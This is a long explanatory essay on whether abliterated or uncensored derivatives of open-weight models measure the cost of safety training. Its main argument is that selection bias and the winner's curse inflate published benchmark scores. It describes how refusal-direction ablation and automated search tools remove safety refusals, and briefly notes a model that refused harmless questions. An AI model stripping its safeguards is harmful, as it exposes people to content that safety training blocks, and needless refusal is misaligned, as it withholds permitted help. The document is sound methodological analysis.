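# Selection bias in published uncensored language models as evidence on the cost of safety training

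## What are uncensored models, and why compare them with their originals?

An uncensored model is a language model that someone has altered so that it refuses fewer requests. The original is usually a model that a company trained to refuse harmful requests and then published for anyone to download. Hobbyists and researchers alter these models and upload the results to Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories there connected with the removal of safety guardrails. People compare altered models with their originals because the two seem to differ only in how readily they refuse. If so, the difference in their scores on the same test of ability would measure the ability lost to safety training. Versions of this inference appear in the trade press, on forums and in research papers, but it rests on assumptions that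 the published models may not meet.

### Weights, training and scores

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are used to calculate the probability of each possible next word in a text. People who use a model through a company's website can only send it text. When a developer releases *open weights*, anyone can download those numbers, run the model on their own hardware and alter it.

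A language model is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a document but poor at answering a question. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked answers that models had produced. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and trained the first to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

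*Safety training* is the part of a model's training that teaches it to refuse requests such as one for bomb-making instructions. Developers also train models to be helpful, and the released model, here called the *original*, reflects both kinds of training. An *uncensored derivative* is a modified copy of the original that refuses less. Some derivatives are *merges*, which people make without further training by combining the weights of two or more existing models, in the simplest case by averaging them.

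A *benchmark score* is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA has questions whose popular answer is false. Every score carries some error because the questions are only a sample of those that could be asked. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports standard errors of about 0.4 points for MMLU and 1.2 to 1.4 points for GSM8K, so two models whose GSM8K scores differ by one point may well be equally good at it.

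### How uncensored derivatives arose

Many of the open chat models of early 2023 learned their refusals from ChatGPT. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford points out that Alpaca, Vicuna, WizardLM and several others were trained on text that ChatGPT had generated, including its refusals. Hartford's answer was to filter the data. The model card for *Wizard Vicuna 13B Uncensored*, which he released that year, describes it as wizard-vicuna-13b trained on a subset of the same dataset, without the responses that "contained alignment / moralizing". Hartford trained the model anew on the filtered data instead of modifying a finished model, which makes it unusual among uncensored models and rather interesting for the question of what safety training costs.

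The following year, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described a much cheaper method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each one depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Suppressing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous. Editing a model's weights to suppress refusal, without the usual further training, has since become known as *abliteration*.

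Describing refusal as a single direction somewhat simplified it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared eleven categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Some components of refusal remained after ablation. By then programmers had written tools that automate the edit. Young ran four of them on sixteen models and benchmarked a handful. The change in GSM8K score ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the tool and the model. The term "abliterated" therefore only loosely describes what was done to a model's weights, and is a poor guide to how the edit affected the model.

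### The alignment tax and the model nobody released

Before uncensored derivatives existed, researchers already worried that alignment might make models less capable. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used the phrase "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses in exchange for better behaviour. They tested a mild intervention, placing a long prompt of exemplary conversations in front of models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models did worse with the prompt, but the large ones did about as well as they had without it, even at writing Python functions.

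Ouyang and colleagues found a clearer loss in performance a few months later. After training with human feedback, their models did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, a commonsense test and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original next-word training back in greatly reduced these losses.

Both teams had the two models they needed and could compare their scores directly, but the losses they measured can't be attributed to safety training alone. The feedback that turned GPT-3 into its successor taught it to follow instructions and stay truthful as well as to avoid harm. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the effect of safety training alone. They gave safety training to models that had already had reasoning training, and found that safety recovered while reasoning got worse.

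Usage has drifted since. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". A definition like that settles in advance what a measurement is supposed to find out. It is better to treat the tax as a quantity whose sign is open. Write O for the original's score on some benchmark, and C for the score of the *counterfactual model*, the one that would have come out of the same training with the safety training left out. The alignment tax on that benchmark is then

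T = C − O.

If T is positive, safety training cost the model some ability; if T is negative, it helped.

No developer of the widely used open models has released the counterfactual model. Developers often release the base model, but it is not a suitable substitute because it also lacks instruction training. Its low score on a question-answering test would make safety training look like a benefit. Outsiders cannot easily build the counterfactual model either. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) observe in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that the safety data behind released models is not public, so anyone who trains an "unaligned" counterpart from scratch may unknowingly change other parts of the training.

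Safety examples can be "left out" of training by dropping them or by replacing them with ordinary instructions. Yoon and colleagues replaced them when they trained a small matched pair of their own, giving one model 20,000 safety examples and the other 20,000 ordinary instructions. The second model therefore had more ordinary training than if they had just dropped the safety examples. Either choice is defensible, but the resulting models might not score the same.

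### The naive estimate

An uncensored derivative looks like a way round all this. It shares the original's architecture, its pretraining and nearly all of its fine-tuning, it refuses much less, and it is free to download. So one takes its score, D, as a stand-in for C and computes

N = D − O,

the derivative's score minus the original's. Yoon and colleagues make a good case for the substitution: abliteration needs none of the developer's training data, so no accidental difference in recipe can creep in.

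Arditi and colleagues published before-and-after scores for the largest model in each family, and these illustrate N. ARC is a set of school science questions, and all figures are percentage points.

| Original | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
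| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, the differences between the derivatives and their originals are small, and neither group is consistently better. On TruthfulQA, every derivative does worse than its original. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this benchmark's questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

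They collected these numbers to check whether their edit had damaged the models. How much safety training had reduced the models' capabilities in the first place is a different question, but readers easily confuse the two because the same subtraction appears to answer both. The forum post *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* concludes from figures of this kind that careful abliteration is "almost free" apart from the drop on TruthfulQA. That is a fair description of the edit's effect on the usual benchmarks, but inferring that safety training was free as well requires another premise.

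Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models* had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion. It noted that Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored stood near the top of a public leaderboard, and offered this as a sign that alignment handicaps a model. But it compared the model with LLaMA and Falcon, which other organisations had built, when the relevant comparison was with the unfiltered wizard-vicuna-13b. The *Wizard Vicuna 13B Uncensored* card lists an average of 49.52 over seven benchmarks for the uncensored model but no figure for the unfiltered one, so it could not have supplied that comparison.

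Researchers also use this method, but more carefully. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) uses it to study behaviour. It gave models tools, along with documents suggesting wrongdoing in an organisation, and counted how often the models contacted outsiders. One Mistral model's rate fell from 27.5 per cent to almost zero after abliteration, and the paper attributes some behaviours of this kind directly to safety training.

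The most thorough example is the study by Yoon and colleagues, who paired four large open models with abliterated versions. They asked both versions harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in six languages, and had a third model judge which answer was more helpful. They call the share of comparisons that the abliterated version wins the "Safety Cost", and report that in most of the models it is higher in other languages than in English.

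### Two conditions

For N to equal T, removing the refusals must restore the counterfactual model. The algebra is short:

N = D − O = (C − O) − (C − D) = T − (C − D).

The naive estimate is the tax minus whatever the derivative still lacks compared with the counterfactual model. Suppose safety training cost a model three points on GSM8K by disturbing weights that it uses for arithmetic. An edit that suppresses refusal leaves that disturbance where it was. The derivative then scores the same as the original, N is zero, and the true tax is three. A row of near-zeros like those above is what one would see if safety training were free, and also what one would see if it were expensive and the edit gave nothing back. (The edit can do harm of its own as well, which widens the gap between C and D.)

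Abliteration removes a behaviour that safety training produced. Other effects of the training may remain, and if Joad and colleagues are right, so may parts of the refusal behaviour. Descriptions of abliteration tend to hide this. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a practitioner's comparison of altered copies of a Google model, says that abliteration "removes that safety training without retraining the model".

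How much this matters depends on what one measures. If the loss consists of needless refusals, an edit that stops them plausibly restores most of it, so the condition is easier to believe for the sensitive-sounding questions that Yoon and colleagues used than for arithmetic. Their main claim also depends less on a perfect edit, because they compare languages with one another. An imperfect edit doesn't distort that comparison as long as it is equally imperfect in each language, and on ordinary multilingual tasks they found little sign that abliteration hurt some languages more than others.

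Yoon and colleagues' matched pair provides a further check. Its Safety Cost was 57.9 per cent in English and 41.5 per cent in Chinese, compared with 57.4 and 55.6 per cent for an abliterated Qwen3 model. The near-match in English may be partly luck, because the pair had 8 billion parameters, the abliterated model had 32 billion, and the safety data differed. Yoon and colleagues claim only that the results agree on the direction of the effect, and say that the experiment does not recover the cost that the released models actually incurred.

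The other condition is that the derivatives tested must be a fair sample of all the ones people made, so that the average of N over the tested models matches the average over all attempts, including those nobody uploaded. Arditi and colleagues met this condition reasonably well. They edited a suite of models chosen beforehand and reported results across the suite, including for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, whose scores changed by more than chance would easily explain.

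Other studies test downloaded models. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* covers 23 variants from Hugging Face, "chosen by popularity and recency". This is a sensible way to find out what users are running, but it is a problem for estimating the alignment tax, because a model's popularity may depend on the scores being averaged.

This condition can fail even when the first one holds. If every edit restored the counterfactual model exactly, measured scores would still vary randomly around the true value, and a maker who tried several versions and uploaded the one with the best result would publish a score that was too high. A larger collection doesn't solve this problem. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* classifies 3,471 of its repositories as newly made uncensored models, as opposed to compressed copies and merges. If their makers all tended to keep the better-scoring attempts, averaging over the whole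 set would reduce the random error but not the bias.

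## Why does the best of many versions look better than it is?

Suppose someone edits the same original model ten times and uploads the version with the highest benchmark score. That score probably overstates the version's ability, even if the maker ran the test honestly and no questions had leaked into the training data. A version can score highest because it is more capable or because it was lucky with the questions, so choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as ability. Statisticians call this overstatement the *winner's curse*.

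### Ability plus luck

Write each version's score as

score = ability + luck.

Ability is the share of questions that the version would get right if tested on every question of that kind. Luck is the difference between its benchmark score and its ability, and it comes mainly from which questions the benchmark contains. If someone chooses a version in advance and tests only that one, its luck is zero on average, because good and bad draws of questions balance out.

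Good and bad luck no longer balance out when a developer uses the scores to choose which version to upload. If all ten versions have the same ability, their scores differ only by luck, so the version with the highest score is the luckiest one.

The argument also works when abilities differ. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which compares the winner with the version that is truly the most able. The winner's score is at least as high as that version's, and its ability is no higher. So the winner's luck, meaning the gap between its score and its ability, is at least as large as the most able version's. A version's true ability doesn't depend on the draw of questions, so the most able version's luck averages zero. The winner's luck therefore averages zero or more.

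### The size of the overstatement

The standard error of a score measures how large its luck typically is. For a model with true accuracy p on a benchmark of n questions, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. About one score in three will differ from the true accuracy by more than that.

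The other ingredient is how lucky the luckiest of several versions tends to be. Call the number of versions k, and let M(k) be the average of the highest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For k versions of equal ability whose luck is independent,

overstatement = standard error × M(k).

M(10) is 1.54, so the highest score among ten equally able versions overstates their ability by 1.54 × 1.79, or about 2.75 points. The table gives the overstatement for other numbers of versions. Its last column assumes that the versions share most of their luck, as explained below.

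| Versions tried | M(k) | Overstatement, independent luck (points) | Overstatement, correlation 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.75 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The overstatement grows fastest over the first few versions. Going from one version to ten adds 2.75 points, while going from ten to a hundred adds less than two more. A longer benchmark reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes four times as many questions. Someone who sees only the published score can't tell which row of the table applies.

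Some papers replace M(k) with the simpler expression √(2 ln k). Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this works only when k is large. For four versions, it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03. For ten, it is still about 40 per cent too high.

Picking the best version inflates its score only on the benchmark the maker used to pick it. If the maker picked the version with the highest GSM8K score and then ran MMLU on that version alone, luck on the arithmetic problems would not raise the MMLU score, which would be as trustworthy as any other single measurement.

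### Luck that versions share

Ten edits of one model do not have independent luck. They have nearly the same weights and give the same answer to most questions. If the benchmark happens to be full of problems that suit the original, all ten versions benefit. So it makes sense to split the luck in two:

score = ability + shared luck + own luck.

Shared luck raises or lowers every version equally and can't affect which one wins. Only a version's own luck can do that. If r is the correlation between the luck of any two versions, the own part has a standard error that is smaller by a factor of √(1 − r), and

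overstatement = standard error × √(1 − r) × M(k).

With r = 0.8, the factor is 0.45, and the overstatement for the best of ten falls from 2.75 points to about 1.2. If the versions were perfectly correlated, there would be nothing to choose between, so there would be no overstatement.

The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, but anyone who has the versions' answers can calculate the real one. Hu and Tang note that when two models take the same test, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right add noise to the difference between their scores. If two versions are both 80 per cent accurate, a correlation of 0.8 means that there are 32 such questions in a test of 500, or 6.4 per cent. Lighter edits might produce versions that differ on only 10 of the 500. The score of the best of ten versions would then overstate its ability by about 0.7 points.

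The original model is closely related to all these versions, so the luck they share on a test also affects its score on the same test. Subtracting its score from the winner's removes that shared luck. The original also has luck of its own, but this is zero on average because the maker did not pick the original for its score. The winner's own luck is positive on average because it helped that version get chosen, and subtracting the original's score does not remove it.

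Suppose the original model has a true accuracy of 80 per cent, each of the ten edited versions is exactly 1 point less accurate, and the benchmark is 2 points too easy for this family of models. The original will score 82 on average and the edited versions 81, but the best of the ten will score about 82.2. The naive estimate, D − O, is then +0.2, so an edit that lowered accuracy appears to have raised it slightly.

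(The original's developer may also have chosen it from several candidates by the same public benchmark. Its score would then carry some selected luck as well, which would offset part of the derivative's.)

With the standard errors that Young reported and a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten equally good versions would gain about 0.9 points on GSM8K and about 0.3 on MMLU from luck alone. Most of the differences on those two benchmarks in Arditi and colleagues' table are no larger, so a similar table compiled from models that makers had picked by score would be hard to interpret.

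### Does the formula hold for real language models?

Hu and Tang tested a version of this model on systems that try to improve themselves. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, scored each on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions, which played no part in writing or choosing them.

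For replacements made in the first round, the expected overstatement was calculated using an earlier pilot to estimate how good the rewrites usually were. With 16 questions in the selection set, the predicted average overstatement was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. With 64 questions, the prediction was 3.8 and the observed value was 3.2. With 256, the prediction was 1.3 and the observed value was 0.1. The agreement is good on average but much worse for individual tasks. For banking queries with 16 selection questions, for example, the prediction was 7.0 points and the observed value was 12.9.

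After many rounds on the same questions, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These systems changed a model's instructions, not its weights, so the exact figures don't transfer to uncensored derivatives. But the formula doesn't depend on what makes the candidates differ.

Hu and Tang also describe how the problem can arise with only one candidate. Suppose a maker produces a single version and uploads it only if it scores higher than the original. If the version is truly worse by one standard error of the difference between the two scores, it will still beat the original about one time in six. In those cases, its measured gain will overstate its true gain by 1.53 standard errors on average. In the 500-question example with a correlation of 0.8, one standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so a version that is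 truly 1.1 points worse would appear 0.6 points better on average when published. Readers therefore need to know both how many versions a maker tried and whether the maker would have published a disappointing result.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, traces it to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, and Thaler (1988) credits the same three Atlantic Richfield engineers with the first discussion of the idea. Oil companies were bidding for the right to drill in tracts whose contents nobody knew. Each company made its own estimate, and the one with the most optimistic estimate tended to win. The engineers hypothesized that a company's estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*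 quotes their hypothesis and then supports it with a formal model.

They started from the claim, reported in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, that companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases in the 1960s and 1970s. The same source reports that economists have often disputed whether the curse exists. A bidder who understands the effect can bid less and avoid the loss, so it is unclear how many companies overpaid. The selection effect on the estimates is there either way, and it misleads anyone who takes the winning estimate at face value, as a reader does when copying a score from a model card.

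A maker of uncensored models estimates the value of many versions and keeps the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler analysed this kind of choice in 2006 and called the resulting problem the *optimizer's curse*. They considered a decision-maker who commissions an analysis of several projects and approves the one with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the approved project will on average be worth less than its estimate. They also saw that shared errors matter less. If the estimates for every plan to develop an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil it holds, an error in that guess shifts all the estimates and has little effect on which plan is chosen.

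### Overstated compared with what?

The size of the winner's curse depends on what one compares the winning score with. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that earlier work had used for different purposes. They study commercial experiments in which a company tries several versions of something, such as a web page, and adopts the best.

- The *selective winner's curse* is the winner's measured value minus the winner's own true value.
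- The *global winner's curse* is the winner's measured value minus the true value of whichever option is really best.
- *Regret* is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the winner. It is what the company loses by adopting the wrong one.

Suppose two versions of a model have true accuracies of 79 and 78 per cent. The first scores 79.5 and the second 80.4, so the maker uploads the second. The selective curse is 80.4 − 78 = 2.4 points, the global curse is 80.4 − 79 = 1.4, and the regret is 79 − 78 = 1. The selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret. If all the versions are equally good, the regret is zero and the two curses are equal, as in the worked example above.

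Berman and colleagues also distinguish experiments that look for the best option from "champion-challenger" experiments, in which a company already has a well-tested default and tests whether a new option is better. Uncensored models resemble the second kind, with the original as the champion and the edited versions as the challengers. The naive estimate is the best-scoring challenger's measured gain over the champion. Berman and colleagues expect most challengers to bring no improvement when the default is already well optimised. That seems fair for small edits to a model that its developer has tuned at great expense, and this is when an apparent gain is most likely to be luck.

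Comparison with a control is even more useful for benchmarks than it is in business, because two language models can answer exactly the same questions, so the luck they share cancels. In a commercial experiment, different people see the different web pages, so the control group has its own independent luck.

Berman and colleagues link the champion-challenger case to the global curse. For the cost of safety training, the selective curse seems the better choice, because the derivative's score is supposed to represent the ability of the published model. A better version that the maker left unpublished makes no difference to the error in that score.

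### Luck and real differences

In most of the examples so far, the versions were equally able. In practice some edits damage the model more than others, and a maker who picks by score will tend to avoid the damaging ones, so part of the winner's lead is real.

Luck also adds less to the winner's score when the versions really differ, because a clearly better version will usually win whatever questions come up. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) considers three alternatives with equally spaced true values. The winner's overstatement is 0.85 standard errors when all three are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard error apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of a mistake in the simulation, and Ben-Haim still reproduces those numbers. The corrected values show that luck remains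 a problem even when the alternatives differ quite a lot. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) concludes more generally that such differences can only reduce the bias. The 1.2 points in the worked example are therefore the most that luck would add on average to the best of ten versions with that much luck of their own, provided the maker uploads the winner whatever its score.

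A simple rule divides the winner's lead over the average version into its two parts. If true ability and own luck both follow a normal distribution, the real share of the lead is

variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of own luck).

In the example, each version's own luck has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the versions' true abilities vary by the same amount, the best of ten will lead the average version by about 1.7 points. Half of that lead is luck, so it would shrink to about 0.9 points on a fresh set of questions.

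The retest has to use new questions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, rerunning the old benchmark will produce exactly the same score, including the part that was due to luck. A rerun can therefore catch a reporting mistake but not the winner's curse.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Leaderboards that rank many models favor lucky models in the same way. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction based on resampling the questions. In a well-documented case, developers privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before publishing one. Visitors to this website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model.

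Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The site did not require companies to publish the results for every variant, so a company could test many and publish only the best.

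Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. They had no access to the private variants' scores, so their count shows that some companies could choose among many results, but not how much this raised any company's published score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test in which two identical copies of one of Cohere's models were submitted to Chatbot Arena under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is not surprising, but a company that published only the higher score would have ranked higher without improving its model. The paper also reports scores of 1,059 and 1,097 for two different variants of a larger model. That gap could reflect luck, ability or both.

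In a simulation of variants with an average true score of 1,200, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives an increase of about 100 points from only ten variants, which is hard to reconcile with the simulation.) They also showed that a company whose models were weaker on average could overtake a stronger rival that submitted only one model.

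The paper describes the whole increase as bias, including the part due to real differences between variants. Its formula can separate the two. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If 50 variants are identical, all of the winner's lead is luck. The paper puts that lead at 17.7 points, using the approximation √(2 ln k), but the exact value of M(50) gives about 14. If the variants' true scores instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner leads the average variant by about 47 points. Roughly 43 of those points are real, and only about 4 would disappear if the same model were scored on a new set of votes.

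Singh and colleagues are right that more votes would not remove the larger part. Whether that part counts as bias depends on the question. It gives a company an unfair advantage over one that could submit only one variant, but a user who downloads the winning model does get the extra ability. Similarly, retesting published uncensored derivatives on new questions would give them fair scores, but those scores would still be higher than the average for all the versions their makers tried, because the discarded versions really were worse.

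## How do removal tools choose which version to keep?

Automated tools for making uncensored models edit the same original many times with different settings, score each result and keep one, so the maker no longer has to compare versions by hand. Selection therefore begins before anything is uploaded, and the maker may never look at the rejected versions.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, ran 42 searches of this kind and reported every completed trial. Young tested whether newer models resist refusal removal better than older ones and found that it depended on the model and the method. The paper also contains most of the information needed to work out how a tool's choices affect the figures its users publish.

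### What the tools measure

In each search, an open-source tool made about 100 versions of one original model. It picked the settings for the first 30 at random and used earlier results to propose the rest. It scored each version on the number of refusals among 100 harmful prompts, which it counted by looking for stock phrases near the start of each answer. It also scored how far each version differed from the original on 100 harmless prompts, because a badly damaged model may also stop refusing.

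The measure of distance is *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. If p(w) and q(w) are the two models' probabilities for the word w, then

KL divergence = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w)/q(w)),

summed over all words. It is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose one model begins its answer with "Sure" 90 per cent of the time and "Here" 10 per cent of the time, while the other does so 80 and 20 per cent of the time. The divergence is then about 0.04. The tool calculated it only for the first word of each answer (strictly the first token, which may be a piece of a word). This is quick, but it leaves the rest of the answer unexamined.

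The two aims usually conflict, because a stronger edit tends to remove more refusals but also disturb the model more. A search therefore ends with a shortlist of versions that no other version beats on both scores. If nobody chooses from it, the tool exports the version with the fewest refusals, however much it diverges from the original model. Young replaced this default with a fixed rule for all 42 searches, which discarded every version above a set limit on divergence and kept the remaining one with the fewest refusals, using lower divergence to break ties.

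### Which figures does this selection distort?

The refusal count from a search is subject to the winner's curse, because some versions happen to refuse fewer of the 100 prompts than their overall refusal rate would predict. Suppose ten versions would each refuse 20 per cent of all harmful requests. A count on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4, and if the versions' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8, the lowest of the ten counts will be about 17. A model card that reports this count understates the refusal rate by about three percentage points. The divergence figure may also be too low, since a version may have stayed under the limit by luck.

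The calculation uses ten versions instead of 100 because clearly worse versions have little chance of winning. The number of real contenders in a search is hard to predict. A search that learns from its results produces more of them as it goes on, because it keeps trying settings close to those that did well. In 34 of Young's 42 searches, the winning count had appeared by the 75th trial, but in the other eight the best count was still falling after that.

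A maker can avoid the problem by counting refusals again on held-out prompts, provided the unedited model refuses some of them. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested an edit meant to remove a Qwen model's refusals to discuss Tiananmen. The researchers used four of the eight prompts both to choose the strength of the edit and to test it. In an appendix, they repeated the test with two prompts for choosing and two others for testing, and concluded that this resolved the concern. However, the unedited model had refused neither of the two test prompts, so those prompts could not have revealed a failure to remove refusals. Better evidence comes from a separate set of eight adversarial prompts, of which the edited model refused at most one.

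Benchmark scores are in a different position. The search makes no use of benchmark questions, so a version can't win by being lucky with them. The winner's ability may still differ from that of the average version if ability happens to go along with the scores that the tool does use. Let r be the correlation between the selection score and ability across the versions of one original. If both roughly follow a normal distribution, and the winner is z standard deviations better than average on the selection score, then

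expected lead in ability = r × z × standard deviation of ability.

The best of 100 versions is about 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the average version. If the versions' abilities have a standard deviation of one point, the winner will on average be 0.75 points more able than the average version when r is 0.3, and 0.75 points less able when r is −0.3. Either difference would persist on new questions.

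The sign of r isn't obvious. A preference for few refusals favours heavy edits, which probably do more damage, while a limit on divergence favours light ones. A tool that combines the two could keep a version that is more or less able than those it discards. Young's results can't settle this, because Young benchmarked only the versions that were kept.

If the maker also uses a benchmark to choose from the shortlist, or from the winners of several searches, the winner's curse applies to that benchmark score too.

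### How able were the versions that won?

Young started from ten original models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, in five pairs of an older and a newer release. Two pairs came from the Qwen family and the others from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. Eight of the models went through four editing methods each and the two smallest went through five, for a total of 42 searches. Out of 4,199 completed trials, 42 versions were kept.

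Young then retested the remaining models, along with eight that others had published, on 972 harmful and 350 harmless held-out prompts. Young also ran the models on five benchmarks: 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), 500 from GSM8K, IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), and HumanEval and MBPP (two sets of short programming tasks).

The fixed rule makes these results unusually useful. One of the 42 survivors still refused about as often as its original, and Young's results include it even though a hobbyist would probably not have uploaded it. However, Young did not preregister the study and added several analyses after seeing the held-out results. This weakens its hypothesis tests more than the benchmark scores, which Young published for every survivor.

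The average change over the five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the version. Across all 42 versions, the mean loss in Young's figures was about half a point. Programming scores fell most, with a mean loss of 1.3 points on MBPP compared with 0.2 on GSM8K. The largest single loss, 13.2 points, was also on MBPP. In Young's 2025 comparison of four tools, the greatest losses were on GSM8K, so the benchmark most affected by editing seems to vary with the models and tools.

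Many individual changes are too small to interpret. A single score had a standard error between 0.7 and 3.9 points, and Young treats differences of one or two points as noise. This is somewhat cautious, since an edited model and its original share much of their random error, which cancels when their scores are compared. But HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and one edited version of Olmo-3.1-32B gained 4.9 points on it by solving eight more. The same version lost 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro.

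The scores also show what would have happened if a maker had run every search on each original and uploaded only the version with the best average over the five benchmarks. The table compares that version with the average of all the versions made from the same original. All changes are in percentage points.

| Original | Versions | Average change | Change in the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
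| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 4 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Mean | | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Eight of the ten original models lost ability on average across the removal methods. If only the best version of each had been visible, eight of the ten would have appeared to gain ability. Looking only at the best versions shifts the mean change by about 0.7 points and reverses its sign. If the chance errors in the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.8, they could account for up to about 0.4 points of that shift. These amounts are small, but the quantity that the naive estimate is meant to measure is also small.

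### Does low divergence protect ability?

A maker might hope that a limit on divergence keeps damaged versions out. In Young's data, the divergence measured during the search had almost no relation to the change in ability. Across 56 edited models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.29 to +0.24. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the models with more divergence always lost more ability, and 0 that there was no such tendency.)

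Young also measured divergence over whole answers. For this, Young took the original's own answers to the 350 harmless held-out prompts and calculated how much less probable each word became under the edited model:

divergence over full answers = average of (ln p(word) under the original − ln p(word) under the edited model).

Divergence over full answers had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in ability, with an interval from −0.66 to −0.24. It makes sense that this measure does better than divergence on the first word, since an edit can leave the first word of an answer unchanged and still spoil a line of code further down. But it is still far from a reliable guide. The survivor with the largest average loss, 4.2 points, had a divergence of 0.055 over full answers, while another had a divergence of 0.279 and lost only 2.2 points.

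The range from −4.2 to +0.9 also leaves out four control models, which Young made with a modified version of one of the methods. They were selected by the same rule, under the same limit on divergence, yet one lost 21.4 points on average and 53 on HumanEval, and another lost 8.1 on average. A low divergence figure on a model card is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its abilities, at least if the maker measured divergence only on the first word.

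Putting Young's correlation of −0.03 into the formula for r would not show that selection by divergence has no effect on ability. The correlation compares winners from different searches, and all of them had passed the limit. Within one search, the discarded versions include some that diverged far more, and among those the relation between divergence and ability could be much stronger. A limit may well exclude badly damaged models even if divergence below it barely predicts ability.

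### How much does chance affect the search?

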